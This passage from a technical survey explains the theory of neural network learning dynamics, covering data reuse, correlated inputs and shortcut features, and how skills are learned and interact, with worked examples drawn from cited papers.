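One-pass theory averages over the next sample while holding the weights fixed. With reuse, the weights depend on every sample after the first step, so that average gives the wrong answer. Dandi and colleagues instead used dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), which physicists developed for spin glasses. It follows a representative sample through training. If h_t is the sum that a neuron computes on this sample at step t, then

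h_t = ω_t - η Σ_(r<t) R(t, r) e_r,

where ω_t is Gaussian, η is the step size, and e_r is the derivative of the loss on this sample at the earlier step r. R(t, r) measures how much a small push to the weights at step r still affects them at step t. The sum over earlier steps is the trace that the sample has left in the weights, and it makes h_t non-Gaussian. For a fresh sample it would be zero.

A similar equation describes a representative weight. The values of R and the covariances of the Gaussian terms are averages over these equations, so the solution must be self-consistent, as in the mean-field limit of wide networks. Each step depends only on earlier ones, so a computer can solve the equations forward in time. DMFT still treats different samples as independent, but only after including their combined effect in these averages. It is exact when n and d go to infinity in proportion and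 the number of steps stays fixed.

### How large the first step must be

The trace helps only if it is strong enough to affect the second gradient. Tsiolis and colleagues analysed training that takes two steps on each sample, the first of size η, before moving on to the next. The first step leaves a trace of about ηd times the label. For z³ - 3z and a suitable activation function, their formula gives the number of samples as the smaller of

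d²  and  d/(ηd)²,

ignoring logarithms. At the largest step they allow, where ηd is about 1, the number is of order d. A first step ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many samples. Once ηd falls below 1/√d, or 0.014 for 5,000 inputs, reuse no longer helps and the one-pass count returns.

They also found a way to gain from a single visit to each sample, by updating the output weight first and then using its new value to update the hidden weights on the same sample. The second update then contains y², which reduces the number of samples needed to learn z³ - 3z from order d² to about d if the first update is large enough. In simulations with 50 inputs, changing the size of the first update produced both regimes.

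Step size matters in wide networks too. Moniri and Hassani studied a network of width N trained with two steps of size N^a and N^b, where a and b are below 1/2. They showed that the number of new directions after the second step is b/(1/2 - a), rounded down. If a + b is less than 1/2, there are none, and two steps on the same batch are equivalent to one larger step. They also tested z³ - 3z with 14,000 inputs, 40,000 samples and 20,000 neurons, using a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, which gives two new directions. The weights aligned with the hidden direction when the second step reused the batch, but not when it used a fresh one.

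The effect of reusing data is less clear when the steps are infinitely small. Tsiolis and colleagues observe that the best proved bounds on how many samples such training needs still depend on the information exponent, even though it uses all the data continuously. Dandi and colleagues nevertheless expect it to benefit from reuse. This is plausible because the effects of many small steps on the same sample can add up, whereas Tsiolis and colleagues allow only two steps per sample.

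### Thresholds for even targets

Targets that are even functions can still be learned if the number of steps grows with d. One-pass training needs about d log d samples to learn y = z², and Kovačević and colleagues studied whether using the full dataset at every step could remove the logarithm. They found that it could not when the neuron computes the plain square and the loss rewards correlation with the labels.

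The obstacle is again the influence of individual samples. In this setting, training finds the leading eigenvector of the matrix (2/n) Σ_i y_i x_i x_iᵀ. A single sample with label y contributes an eigenvalue of about 2yd/n, and the largest of n labels is about 2 ln n. The average of the matrix along the hidden direction is 6 for any n and d. If n is much smaller than d log d, the sample with the largest label contributes more than the hidden direction. Truncating the square so that no label can be very large solves this, and about d samples are then enough. For the truncated target with squared error and small starting weights, Kovačević and colleagues also proved that order log d steps recover the hidden direction exactly.

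Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, worked out the constant in front of d for particular networks. They used DMFT to follow the first steps of training, then calculated the curvature of the loss around the weights those steps reach. The loss surface curves downwards in a direction that correlates with u only when there is enough data. In that case, the network's small initial alignment with u, about 1/√d, can grow exponentially, so the network would learn u after a number of steps proportional to log d.

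For a single neuron with a smooth activation function and the target z², the predicted threshold is about 6.0 samples per input dimension, which agreed well with simulations using 1,000 to 4,000 inputs. The best known efficient algorithm needs only 0.5, so gradient descent is not optimal even when it reuses data. Much of the gap comes from the random start, since starting from a good initial estimate of u reduced the data requirement about fivefold. Montanari and Wang proved their curvature results for any fixed number of steps, but the claim that this curvature drives the later learning rests on a heuristic argument and the simulations.

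Their theory also accounts for a form of grokking, or delayed generalisation. In a run with 5,000 inputs and 87,500 samples, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its starting value. Later, the weights aligned with the hidden direction and the gap between the two losses closed. One-pass theory cannot describe this gap, because the average loss on fresh training samples is the test loss.

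### Where the fresh-data theory still holds

The information exponent remains a good guide to training that uses each sample once. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) finds that one-pass training on a single-index target still needs roughly d^(k-1) steps, or d when k = 1. The one-pass theory is also accurate for targets that correlate directly with z. In simulations by Dandi and colleagues, one-pass and multi-pass training both found the hidden direction of a tanh target within a few steps. Once multi-pass training has found a direction, existing one-pass results describe how training can be completed with fresh samples.

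Training for one pass does not guarantee that the samples are independent. Dandi and colleagues point out that real datasets contain many similar examples, and they expect one-pass training on such data to behave more like reuse. An update on one example changes the network's response to other inputs in proportion to their overlap with that example, so it also affects the response to a similar input seen later. This effect is useful to the extent that the two examples have similar labels. By contrast, independent Gaussian inputs with 5,000 coordinates typically overlap by only about 1.4 percent.

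## How do correlated inputs change what is learned, and how fast?

Correlated inputs can make a target far easier to learn or keep a network from learning it at all, and theories that assume independent inputs predict neither effect. Correlations help when the target depends on both an easily found feature and a harder one correlated with it. They mislead the network when an easy input usually predicts the label but isn't part of the rule that determines it.

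Most of the theories in the previous section use a product distribution, in which the input coordinates are independent, usually fair ±1 bits or a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) says theorists choose such inputs because a few numbers, such as the alignment with a hidden direction, then describe the whole course of training. Real data are much more redundant. The paper cites estimates that the 784 pixels of an MNIST image vary along only about 15 dimensions, and CIFAR-10 images along about 50.

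### Why parities look hard

A parity is the product of k of the d input bits. If the bits are independent and fair, knowing z₁ and z₂ does not help predict the label z₁z₂z₃, because z₃ is equally likely to be +1 or -1. No group of fewer than k bits predicts the label better than chance, so a network cannot find the relevant bits one at a time. Any two different parities are also uncorrelated, so a candidate parity with two of the three bits right matches the labels no better than one with none right.

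*Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers have proved that one-pass training can learn a parity of k bits at the rate conjectured for a leap of k, or about 10,000 samples for three bits among 100 inputs. The difficulty comes from the training method, since solving a system of linear equations recovers the relevant bits from roughly as many samples as there are inputs.

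A modest correlation changes the problem. Suppose each pair of the three relevant bits has a correlation of 0.2. Since z₃² = 1, the correlation between the label and z₃ is

E[z₁z₂z₃ · z₃] = E[z₁z₂] = 0.2,

and the same holds for z₁ and z₂. Each relevant bit now agrees with the label 60 percent of the time, while the others agree 50 percent of the time. In 400 samples, chance correlations are typically about 0.05, so the three relevant bits stand out clearly among 100. The first gradient step contains these same averages and can pick out all three bits at once.

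Whether a network can learn efficiently also depends on its starting weights. Abbe and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network can efficiently learn the parity of all d bits if its hidden weights start at +1 or -1. Each neuron's sum then gives the number of inputs that disagree with its weights, and whether that number is odd or even determines the parity. They also proved that, with Gaussian starting weights, a noisy version of gradient descent does no better than guessing in any polynomial number of steps.

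### An easy direction that leads to a hard one

In *Sliding down the stairs*, Bardone and Goldt ask why networks learn so quickly from the higher cumulants of real images. In theory, one-pass training on d-dimensional inputs needs about d^(p-1) samples to find a single direction from a cumulant of order p. They study networks that must distinguish Gaussian noise from inputs that differ from it along two directions, u and v. Along u, a Gaussian hidden variable λ adds extra variance. Along v, as in the spiked cumulant task, a hidden variable ν, equal to +1 or -1, gives the distribution two peaks without changing the variance. If λ and ν are independent, v can be detected only from the fourth and higher cumulants.

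They proved that a single neuron trained in small enough steps takes about d³ samples to find v, but d log² d are enough to find u. With 128 inputs, and ignoring constants, that is 2 million samples compared with 3,000. If λ and ν are positively correlated, d log² d samples can be enough to find both directions.

The reason is visible in the equations for the neuron's alignments with u and v. Early in training, and leaving out smaller terms, they are

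dα_u/dt = aα_u + cα_v  and  dα_v/dt = cα_u + bα_v³,

where c is zero if the hidden variables are independent. With 128 inputs, both alignments start at about 0.09. Without c, the push towards v is proportional to the cube of this number, about 0.0007. With c, α_v also receives a push proportional to α_u, which is growing exponentially. The two alignments must start with the same sign, or each will push the other towards zero. A single neuron therefore benefits in only half of all runs, but a wide network will contain some neurons that start with matching signs.

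Tilting u towards v does not produce this speed-up if λ and ν remain independent. In simulations with 512 neurons, making ν the sign of λ reduced the time before the network used the non-Gaussian structure from over a million steps to about 10,000. It also removed the long plateaus from the loss curve, making it resemble the smooth curve of the same network on CIFAR-10. This is only weak evidence that real images contain this kind of dependence, since other kinds of structure could also smooth the curve.

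Although the correlation makes v visible in the covariance matrix, the networks still went on to use non-Gaussian structure. As the first section described, their losses on the original inputs and the matching Gaussian inputs eventually separated. Bardone and Goldt conclude that the covariance gives some neurons an initial alignment with v, which lets them learn from the higher cumulants much sooner.

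### Many noisy copies of a few hidden variables

Cornacchia and Massoulié study inputs that are noisy copies of a few hidden bits. They divide the d inputs into N clusters, each with its own hidden bit s_i. Every input in cluster i equals s_i times a random number with its own mean, and the label can be any function of the hidden bits.

For example, take 300 inputs in three equal clusters, where each input copies its cluster's hidden bit but flips it with probability 0.2. In a cluster of 100, correct copies outnumber flipped ones by 60 on average, give or take 8, so the sum of the cluster gives the hidden bit almost without error. The network starts without information about which inputs belong together, but its random starting weights already provide a useful signal. Each hidden bit affects a neuron through 100 weights of typical size 1/√300, and their combined effect is typically about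 0.35. This effect stays the same as d grows, provided the clusters grow too. If the inputs were independent, each relevant bit would affect the neuron through one weight of about 0.06, which would shrink as d grew.

They proved that about log² d samples are then enough to learn any function of the hidden bits. The training procedure takes one gradient step on the hidden layer and then trains only the output layer. The proof requires the number of hidden bits, N, to stay fixed, every cluster to carry a reasonable share of the signal, and the total signal to grow in proportion to d. It also requires a polynomial activation function of degree at least 2^N and a number of neurons that grows as 2^N, which is 8 for three hidden bits but about a million for 20. A second theorem covers ReLU neurons and weaker signals, but only for equal clusters of randomly flipped copies and targets that meet an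 extra condition.

In simulations, both layers of a ReLU network were trained in the ordinary way on the parity of three hidden bits. Once d was large enough, the number of samples needed stayed roughly constant as d increased, but it rose as the flip probability approached one half, where the inputs carry no information about the hidden bits.

They also trained a network to identify three types of blood cell from gene activity levels, many of which rise and fall together. For a given number of training cells, accuracy was nearly the same with any number of genes from 200 upwards. This supports the prediction that the input dimension matters little. However, the three types were already well separated in the data, so the test does not show that clustering makes a hard target such as a parity learnable in practice.

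This model still assumes independence, but at a different level. The hidden bits are independent fair coin flips, and the noise in each input is independent of everything else. Cornacchia and Massoulié expect the result to extend to other distributions of the hidden bits, but have not proved it.

### When an easy input predicts the label

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a harmful correlation. The inputs are d bits, and the label is -x₁x₂, the XOR of the first two bits. A third bit, x₃, is not part of this rule, but it equals the label in most examples and the opposite of the label in the rest, a fraction λ of the data. If λ is one half, all the inputs are independent, and earlier work showed that one-pass training learns the rule from about d samples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

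Every pair of inputs in this model is uncorrelated for any value of λ. The dependence appears only when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are considered together. A researcher who checked the covariance matrix would conclude that the inputs were independent, and whitening the data would change nothing.

LaBonte and Muthukumar trained both layers of a ReLU network with the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification. They proved that if the minority is small enough, the network relies on x₃ even after seeing enough data to learn the rule if x₃ were absent. As d grows, accuracy tends to 100 percent on the majority and to 0 percent on the minority, where guessing would score 50 percent.

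The network initially learns the shortcut faster because x₃ correlates with the label by itself. The initial gradient on the shortcut's weight is about √d times larger than the gradient towards the correct rule. Once the shortcut classifies the majority examples correctly, the network learns little more from them, even though they also follow the correct rule. Under the logistic loss, an example's gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^γ), where γ is its margin, the network's output multiplied by the correct label. At a margin of 5, the gradient is about 75 times smaller than at the start. The minority examples still produce large gradients, but there are too few of them to compensate.

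The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so it covers only extreme correlations. With a fixed minority share, the shortcut stops growing when the pushes from the two groups balance, at a margin of ln((1 - λ)/λ). In a simplified model of one neuron, the correct feature then grows exponentially at rate

2λ(1 - λ) ln((1 - λ)/λ).

This is 0.40 for a minority of 10 percent and 0.09 for 1 percent, so a rarer minority delays learning but doesn't prevent it. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority, several neurons learned the correct rule after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence because it contains no proof for a whole network with fixed λ.

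### Shortcuts in trained networks

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", in which features that a network learns quickly reduce the gradient available for learning others. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses it in networks that stay close to their linear approximation. With squared error, such a network learns independently along certain orthogonal directions, like the sum and difference in the earlier two-input example. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, couples these directions because each example's gradient depends on their combined output. For two coupled features, the paper proves that strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

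The clearest experimental evidence comes from coloured MNIST digits. The network had to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the colour agreed with the label in 80 or 90 percent of training images but only 10 percent of test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that classified every digit correctly by shape would score 75 percent. With standard training, the network scored 23.7 percent on the test images. With the same training on greyscale versions, it scored 73.0 percent, so it could learn the shapes but relied on colour when it was available.

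The paper also tests a remedy, spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights. In the linearised theory, this stops the gradients of different examples from influencing one another. A second experiment trained a network to distinguish blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs. Blond men made up 0.85 percent of the training images.

| Test accuracy | Standard training | Spectral decoupling |
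|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| Hair colour, all images | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| Hair colour, blond men | 40.4% | 83.2% |

These gains fit the starvation account, but the coloured-digit comparison used the test conditions to choose training settings, and the hair-colour version had four settings to tune. Average accuracy on hair colour would not have revealed the problem.

Starvation may not be the only problem. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained parts of image networks on clean data and other parts on data with shortcuts, such as a digit in the corner that indicated the class. Early layers contributed to the drop in accuracy mainly by encoding the shortcut, and later layers mainly by losing features that would have worked on clean images. No single block of layers explained the drop, and the blocks' separate contributions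 generally did not add up to the total.

More data can end the reliance on a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict that a learner switches to a more complex feature when its better predictions save more bits than its longer description adds. For example, if a shortcut is right 90 percent of the time, correcting its errors takes about 0.47 bits per example, so a perfect rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe becomes worthwhile after about 2,100 examples. If the shortcut is right 99 percent of the time, this takes about 12,400 examples, and if it is always right, the learner never switches.

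### Means and covariances come first

Networks also tend to learn simple statistics of their inputs before complex ones. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 and on artificial copies of the dataset. The simplest copy replaced each class with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance. For about 50 steps, a network trained on this copy classified real images as accurately as one trained on real images. Networks trained on two other copies, which also reproduced some higher cumulants, did so for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. A full training run lasted about 78,000 steps, so the Gaussian description was adequate for less than 0.1 percent of it.

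For a single neuron, Refinetti and colleagues derived the order in which input statistics affect learning by expanding the gradient in powers of the weights. The first term moves the weights along the difference between the class means. The next term depends on the covariances, and fourth cumulants enter only after that. The neuron's decision boundary stays flat throughout, so it comes to use more complex statistics without computing a more complex function. Networks pretrained on another image dataset learned in the same order, which suggests that random starting weights are not the cause.

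Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on real images, then tested them on images of one class edited to have the mean and covariance of another. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40 percent of the edited images to the class whose mean and covariance they had been given, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. Later in training, this effect weakened and often disappeared.

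In text, the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single tokens (words or parts of words), pairs and longer sequences. Belrose and colleagues tested language models on artificial text that matched only the frequencies of single tokens or pairs. The models' predictions on this text improved over roughly the first 64 to 256 training steps, then worsened until about step 1,000. They later improved again, apparently because the models had learned to infer the pattern from earlier tokens in the same text.

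Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, found the same order in an image generator that learns by removing noise. For about 1,000 training steps, it removed noise from real images no better than from Gaussian ones with the same mean and covariance. In a simplified model, they proved that learning from the covariance takes about d samples and learning from the fourth cumulant takes at least about d³. If the hidden variables behind the two are correlated, about d samples suffice for both, so the delay depends on the data as well as the order of the statistics.

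The reason for the order in real data is less certain. *Position* (2026) suggests that networks may favour patterns that occur often, and that frequent patterns in natural data happen to be easy to describe with low-order statistics. Experiments that manipulate the training data could help separate these explanations, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers rarely run them at realistic scale because of the cost.

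A theory with Gaussian inputs can therefore be accurate early in training and wrong about what the network eventually uses. Even the early accuracy applies to theories that give each class a Gaussian with its measured mean and covariance, whereas many theories use one Gaussian with equal variance in all directions. Images also do not become Gaussian when viewed more coarsely. Batterman and Woodward's *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* describes woodland photographs in which averaging blocks of up to 32 by 32 pixels left the contrast distribution with the same non-Gaussian shape. If the 1,024 pixels in the largest blocks were independent, their average would be very nearly Gaussian.

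### What simple inputs can isolate

The best argument for independent inputs is that they isolate the role of the target. If the inputs have no structure, any difference in how fast a network learns two targets must come from the targets themselves. Theorists discovered the staircase effect in this way, and it has a close counterpart in structured data. *Sliding down the stairs* gives a target on independent Gaussian inputs,

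H_1(m·x) + H_2(u·x) + H_4(v·x),

whose three directions have information exponents of 1, 2 and 4, so v is by far the slowest to learn. Adding the product (u·x)(v·x) to the target makes v faster to learn. So does keeping the original target and correlating u·x with v·x in the inputs. The independent model therefore identified a real mechanism, although a fast learning curve cannot show whether the target or the inputs caused it.

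The argument fails when a theorist attributes the difficulty to the target alone. In the parity and XOR examples, changing the inputs made the same target much easier or harder to learn. The information exponent and the leap exponent therefore describe a target together with an input distribution. Using them to predict how much data a real task needs requires measuring how its inputs depend on one another, including dependencies that a covariance matrix would miss.

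## Are skills learned independently of one another?

A network learns its skills independently in one exactly solvable case, a linear network with uncorrelated inputs and suitably aligned starting weights. In ordinary networks, skills interact in at least two ways. Common optimizers make skills compete for the same weight updates, and a network may need to learn some skills before it can learn others in a reasonable time. Theories that leave out both effects can still explain why the average loss falls smoothly, but they often mispredict how long a particular skill takes to learn.

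### Separate modes in a linear network

A network with one hidden layer of linear neurons computes W_2W_1x. If the inputs are whitened, the covariances between the inputs and the desired outputs contain everything this network can learn. The singular value decomposition splits the matrix of these covariances into modes, each of which links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs with a strength s. In data about living things, for example, the strongest mode might link the difference between animals and plants to properties such as moving or having roots.

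In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe and colleagues rewrote the training equations in terms of these modes. Let a_k be the list of weights from input pattern k to the hidden neurons, and b_k the list of weights from the hidden neurons to output pattern k. Gradient descent on half the squared error, in very small steps, then gives

da_k/dt = (s_k - a_k·b_k) b_k - Σ_(j≠k) (a_k·b_j) b_j,

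with a matching equation for b_k. The product a_k·b_k is the strength of mode k that the network has learned so far, and the first term moves it towards s_k. The sum contains all the interaction between modes. Each a_k·b_j in it measures how much of input pattern k reaches the wrong output pattern, j.

If every mode starts with its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to the others, these unwanted products start at zero and stay there. Each mode then behaves like the two-weight network from the first section, with s_k in place of the target of 2. If a_k and b_k also start out equal, the learned strength u = a_k·b_k follows

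du/dt = 2u(s - u),  so  u(t) = s/(1 + (s/u_0 - 1)e^(-2st)),

where u_0 is its starting value. This curve is S-shaped. Growth is slow at first because the gradient for each layer is proportional to the weights in the other, and both are small. Apart from a logarithm, the learning time is inversely proportional to the mode's strength.

Suppose two modes have strengths 3 and 1, and both start at 0.001. The network has learned half of the stronger mode by time 1.3 and half of the weaker one by time 3.5. When the stronger mode is 95 percent complete, the weaker one is still below 4 percent. The modes seem to be learned in sequence, although neither affects the other. Steps in a loss curve are therefore not evidence that learning one skill depended on learning another first.

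The modes decouple only if the inputs are whitened, the starting weights are aligned with the modes, and the hidden layer has enough neurons to give every mode its own direction. Alignment matters least in practice, since the same formula is a good approximation when training starts from small random weights. Having too few neurons is a bigger problem. If the network in the example has only one hidden neuron, and all its weights start small and equal, the weaker mode grows a little and then shrinks back to zero as the neuron comes to represent only the stronger one.

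### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied the idea of separate skills to language models. They suggested that these models learn many discrete skills, which they call quanta, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. They assumed that each prediction depends on at most one skill, and that the k-th most common skill has frequency

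p_k ∝ k^(-(α+1)),

where α is a positive number. The network learns the most common skills first. After it has learned n of them, the avoidable part of the loss comes from all the others, so it is proportional to

Σ_(k>n) p_k ≈ constant × n^(-α).

If every skill needs the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the avoidable loss falls as N^(-α). To find how it falls during training, Michaud and colleagues assumed that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. Skill n then takes a time proportional to n^(α+1), so after S steps the network has learned about S^(1/(α+1)) skills. The avoidable loss therefore falls as

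S^(-α/(α+1)).

If α = 0.4, the avoidable loss would fall by a factor of 2.5 with ten times as many parameters, and by a factor of 1.9 with ten times as many training steps.

This argument relies on independence in two places. The loss is a sum with one term per skill, and each skill's learning time depends only on its own frequency. Michaud and colleagues named the independence of skills as a limitation and suggested that a hierarchy might be more realistic. They thought their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

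"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested its theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, each of which was to compute the parity of a particular three of 100 bits. Extra input bits indicated which subtask applied, and the subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. These drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly, as the theory predicts.

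The predicted learning times were less accurate. Learning time grew as p^(-0.81), where p is the subtask's frequency, instead of p^(-1). The rarest subtask was about 6,000 times rarer than the most common one, but by the measured relationship it would take only about 1,150 times as long to learn. The loss fell with an exponent of 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. Using the measured learning times in the derivation raises the prediction only to 0.35. Part of the remaining gap may come from having only 500 subtasks, because the loss falls faster as the network runs out of subtasks to learn.

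For Pythia, a family of language models, the measured exponent for parameters was 0.083, which implies an exponent of 0.077 for training steps. Michaud and colleagues measured between 0.037 and 0.06, so this time the predicted improvement was too fast. Predictions of most individual tokens improved at several model sizes instead of at one, so if discrete skills exist in these models, most predictions must depend on more than one of them.

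### Why separate skills can be a good approximation

A network that starts without any skills has to build each one from weights that other skills also use, so it is not obvious why the quantization model should work even on parities. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, compared a real network with a model in which the skills exist from the start. Its output is

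f(x) = Σ_k a_k b_k g_k(x),

where g_k computes the parity for subtask k and is zero on all other subtasks. Training changes only the strengths a_k and b_k. Each product a_k b_k then follows its own S-shaped curve, at a rate proportional to the frequency of the skill.

Calibrated on the first skill alone, this model closely predicted when a two-layer ReLU network would acquire the others, whether the limit was training time, data or the number of parameters. Both this paper and *Position*, a later paper with the same first author, attribute this to the skills being learned at separate times. The weights useful for a common skill change much faster than those useful for a rare one, so the network nearly finishes learning one skill before it makes progress on the next. Nam and colleagues speculate that this explanation also holds for real networks, where nobody can yet solve the equations for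 how the skills form.

### The domino effect

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found an interaction that this explanation does not cover. They trained a two-layer network on two independent parity tasks, one with frequency 1 and the other with frequency 0.1. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, the rarer task would take ten times as long to learn. With Adam, a widely used optimizer, it took only about twice as long. The network also started to improve rapidly on the rarer task just as it finished learning the common one, which Liu and colleagues call the domino effect.

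The tasks are independent in the data, but the optimizer couples them. Ordinary gradient descent adds the two tasks' gradients. If these are perpendicular, each task progresses as if the other were absent. Adam instead divides the gradient for each weight by a running estimate of its usual size. Sign descent, the simplest version of this idea, moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction set only by the sign of its gradient.

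For example, suppose that on two weights the common task has gradient (0.9, 0.9) and the rare task has the perpendicular gradient (0.1, -0.1). The sum is (1.0, 0.8), with signs (+, +), so the step helps the common task and does nothing for the rare one. Once the common task is nearly complete, its gradient might be (0.05, 0.05). The sum is then (0.15, -0.05), with signs (+, -), so the step helps only the rare task. Because the step is as large as before, the rare task now progresses as fast as the common one did.

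Liu and colleagues simulated learning two perpendicular tasks in a space of 1,000 weights. As the second task became rarer, its learning time under gradient descent grew in inverse proportion to its frequency, while under sign descent it levelled off at twice that of the first task. Adam was in between, with the ratio of the second task's learning time to the first's continuing to grow slowly.

The coupling depends on tasks sharing weights. When Liu and colleagues gave each of four losses its own weight, sign descent reduced all four at the same pace, even though the largest was a thousand times more important than the smallest. When they rotated the coordinates so that every weight affected all four losses, the losses fell one after another. They found a similar difference in networks trained to square two numbers, one of which was zero in 99 percent of examples. An ordinary network learned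 the two squares in sequence, but a network with a separate module for each number did not.

### A model of competition

To describe this competition, Liu and colleagues proposed the Resource model. Let u_i be the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn, starting at 1. In suitable units of time,

du_i/dt = -p_i u_i / (Σ_j p_j u_j + N_0).

The numerator is the size of skill i's gradient, and the denominator is the sum of the gradient sizes for all skills plus N_0, which represents updates wasted on noise. A skill's rate of progress is therefore its share of the denominator.

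Dividing the equation for one skill by the equation for another shows that u_i^(1/p_i) has the same value, C, for every skill, so u_i = C^(p_i). With no waste, adding up the equations gives a total rate of progress of 1, so the elapsed time is the sum of (1 - u_i) over all skills.

Suppose the frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1. When the common skill reaches 99 percent, u_1 is 0.01 and u_2 is 0.01^(1/9), or 0.60, so the elapsed time is 0.99 + 0.40 = 1.39. When the rare skill reaches 99 percent, u_1 is practically zero and the elapsed time is 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. The rare skill therefore takes 1.4 times as long to learn as the common one. If the skills were learned separately, each following du_i/dt = -p_i u_i, it would take 9 times as long. For frequencies of 0.99 and 0.01, the rare skill takes 1.9 times as long with competition, compared with 99 times as long with separate learning.

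Waste makes the skills in the model learn more independently. If N_0 is 0.1, the learning times for the first pair of skills become 1.90 and 6.60, a ratio of 3.5. If N_0 is much larger than the gradients, the denominator is almost constant, so each skill again learns at a rate proportional to its own frequency. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, N_0 increased with the learning rate and with noise in the gradients, and decreased with the batch size. Training settings can therefore affect whether two skills learn independently, even with the same data and network.

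### Two predictions for the scaling exponent

If each skill is much more common than the next and there is no waste, the Resource model reduces to what Liu and colleagues call the Domino model. The network learns one skill at a time and spends the same time on each, so after S steps it has learned a number of skills proportional to S. This changes the predicted loss curve:

| | Quantization model | Domino model |
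|---|---|---|
| Time at which the network learns skill k | k^(α+1) | k |
| Loss exponent for parameters | α | α |
| Loss exponent for training steps | α/(α+1) | α |
| Exponent for steps if α = 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The last row uses the parameter exponent from Chinchilla, DeepMind's study of how a language model's loss depends on its size and training data. The original analysis gave an exponent of 0.28 for data, close to the quantization model's prediction. A later analysis of the same results gave 0.37, closer to the Domino model's. These estimates differ too much to settle which model is right. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling.

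A strict sequence is also implausible for rare skills. With α = 0.4, skill 100 is only 1.4 percent more common than skill 101, so a network would learn them at nearly the same time. But the Domino exponent does not depend on a strict sequence. In the Resource model, the time needed to learn roughly the n most common skills is

An + BN_0 n^(α+1),

where A and B are constants. The first term is the time spent on learning and the second is the time lost to waste. While the first term dominates, the loss falls with the Domino exponent, α. Once n is large enough for the second to dominate, the exponent drops to α/(α+1), as in the quantization model.

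This may be why real networks often fall between the two predictions. Liu and colleagues trained networks on 500 parity subtasks with several settings of Adam. With the best-performing settings, the exponents for training steps tended to be above the quantization model's prediction and below the Domino model's. The settings also affected the exponent for parameters, which neither model explains.

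Word frequencies in language are imbalanced in a way that makes the choice of optimizer important. The k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, so in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, those outside the 170 most common make up about half of all text. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) analyses a linear model that predicts each word from the one before. Gradient descent performs worse on this model as the vocabulary grows, and the 1/k distribution is the worst case. The paper also studies sign descent as a simplified form of Adam, because earlier experiments had found that Adam works better than gradient descent on rare words.

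### Skills that depend on other skills

The tasks in the domino experiment affected each other only through the optimizer, but a network can also use one skill to build another. Liu and colleagues trained a network on three equally common tasks: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The network began learning the third task just after mastering the first two. When they replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated bits, the network took much longer to learn it, which suggests that it had reused the first two skills in the original setup. The order of learning alone would not show this, because a parity of more bits is harder to learn anyway.

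The Resource model can represent a skill's dependence on other skills by multiplying its learning rate by a function that is small until its prerequisites are in place. This lets the model reproduce a hierarchy that the theorist already knows about, but it has not yet been able to infer one from training data. For the unrelated parity, Liu and colleagues also had to set the frequency by hand, to 0.0045 at first and 0.08 after 2,000 steps, to match the learning curve.

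Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a much stronger effect. They used four basic subtasks, each the parity of a different set of four bits, and a composite subtask, the parity of all sixteen. They trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on all five subtasks in equal proportions, and 27 learned the composite within two billion samples, typically needing no more than 200 million. When they trained 40 networks on the composite alone, none learned it within two billion samples.

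If the skills were learned independently, the opposite would happen. Removing the basic subtasks makes the composite five times as common in the training data, so the quantization model predicts that the network will learn it five times sooner. Michaud and colleagues suggest that networks trained on everything compute the four small parities in the first hidden layer and combine them in the second, so the second layer has to learn a parity of only four values instead of sixteen.

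Depth helped, as this explanation predicts. Of the 40 networks with only one hidden layer, 19 learned the composite, and did so much more slowly. But even these networks benefited from the basic subtasks, so combining results in a later layer cannot be the whole explanation. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that developers can train many narrow systems on narrow data, such as self-driving cars, which do not need to learn from a large collection of text.

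A skill's prerequisites can differ from the ones a person would choose. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) studies transformers that learn arithmetic. People working by hand usually start with the lowest digit, but these models learned the highest digits first. When the experimenters disrupted the higher digits, the models learned the lower ones much later or not at all. Most error rates on the lower digits were still close to those of random guessing after hundreds of thousands of training steps.

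### The order in which language models learn

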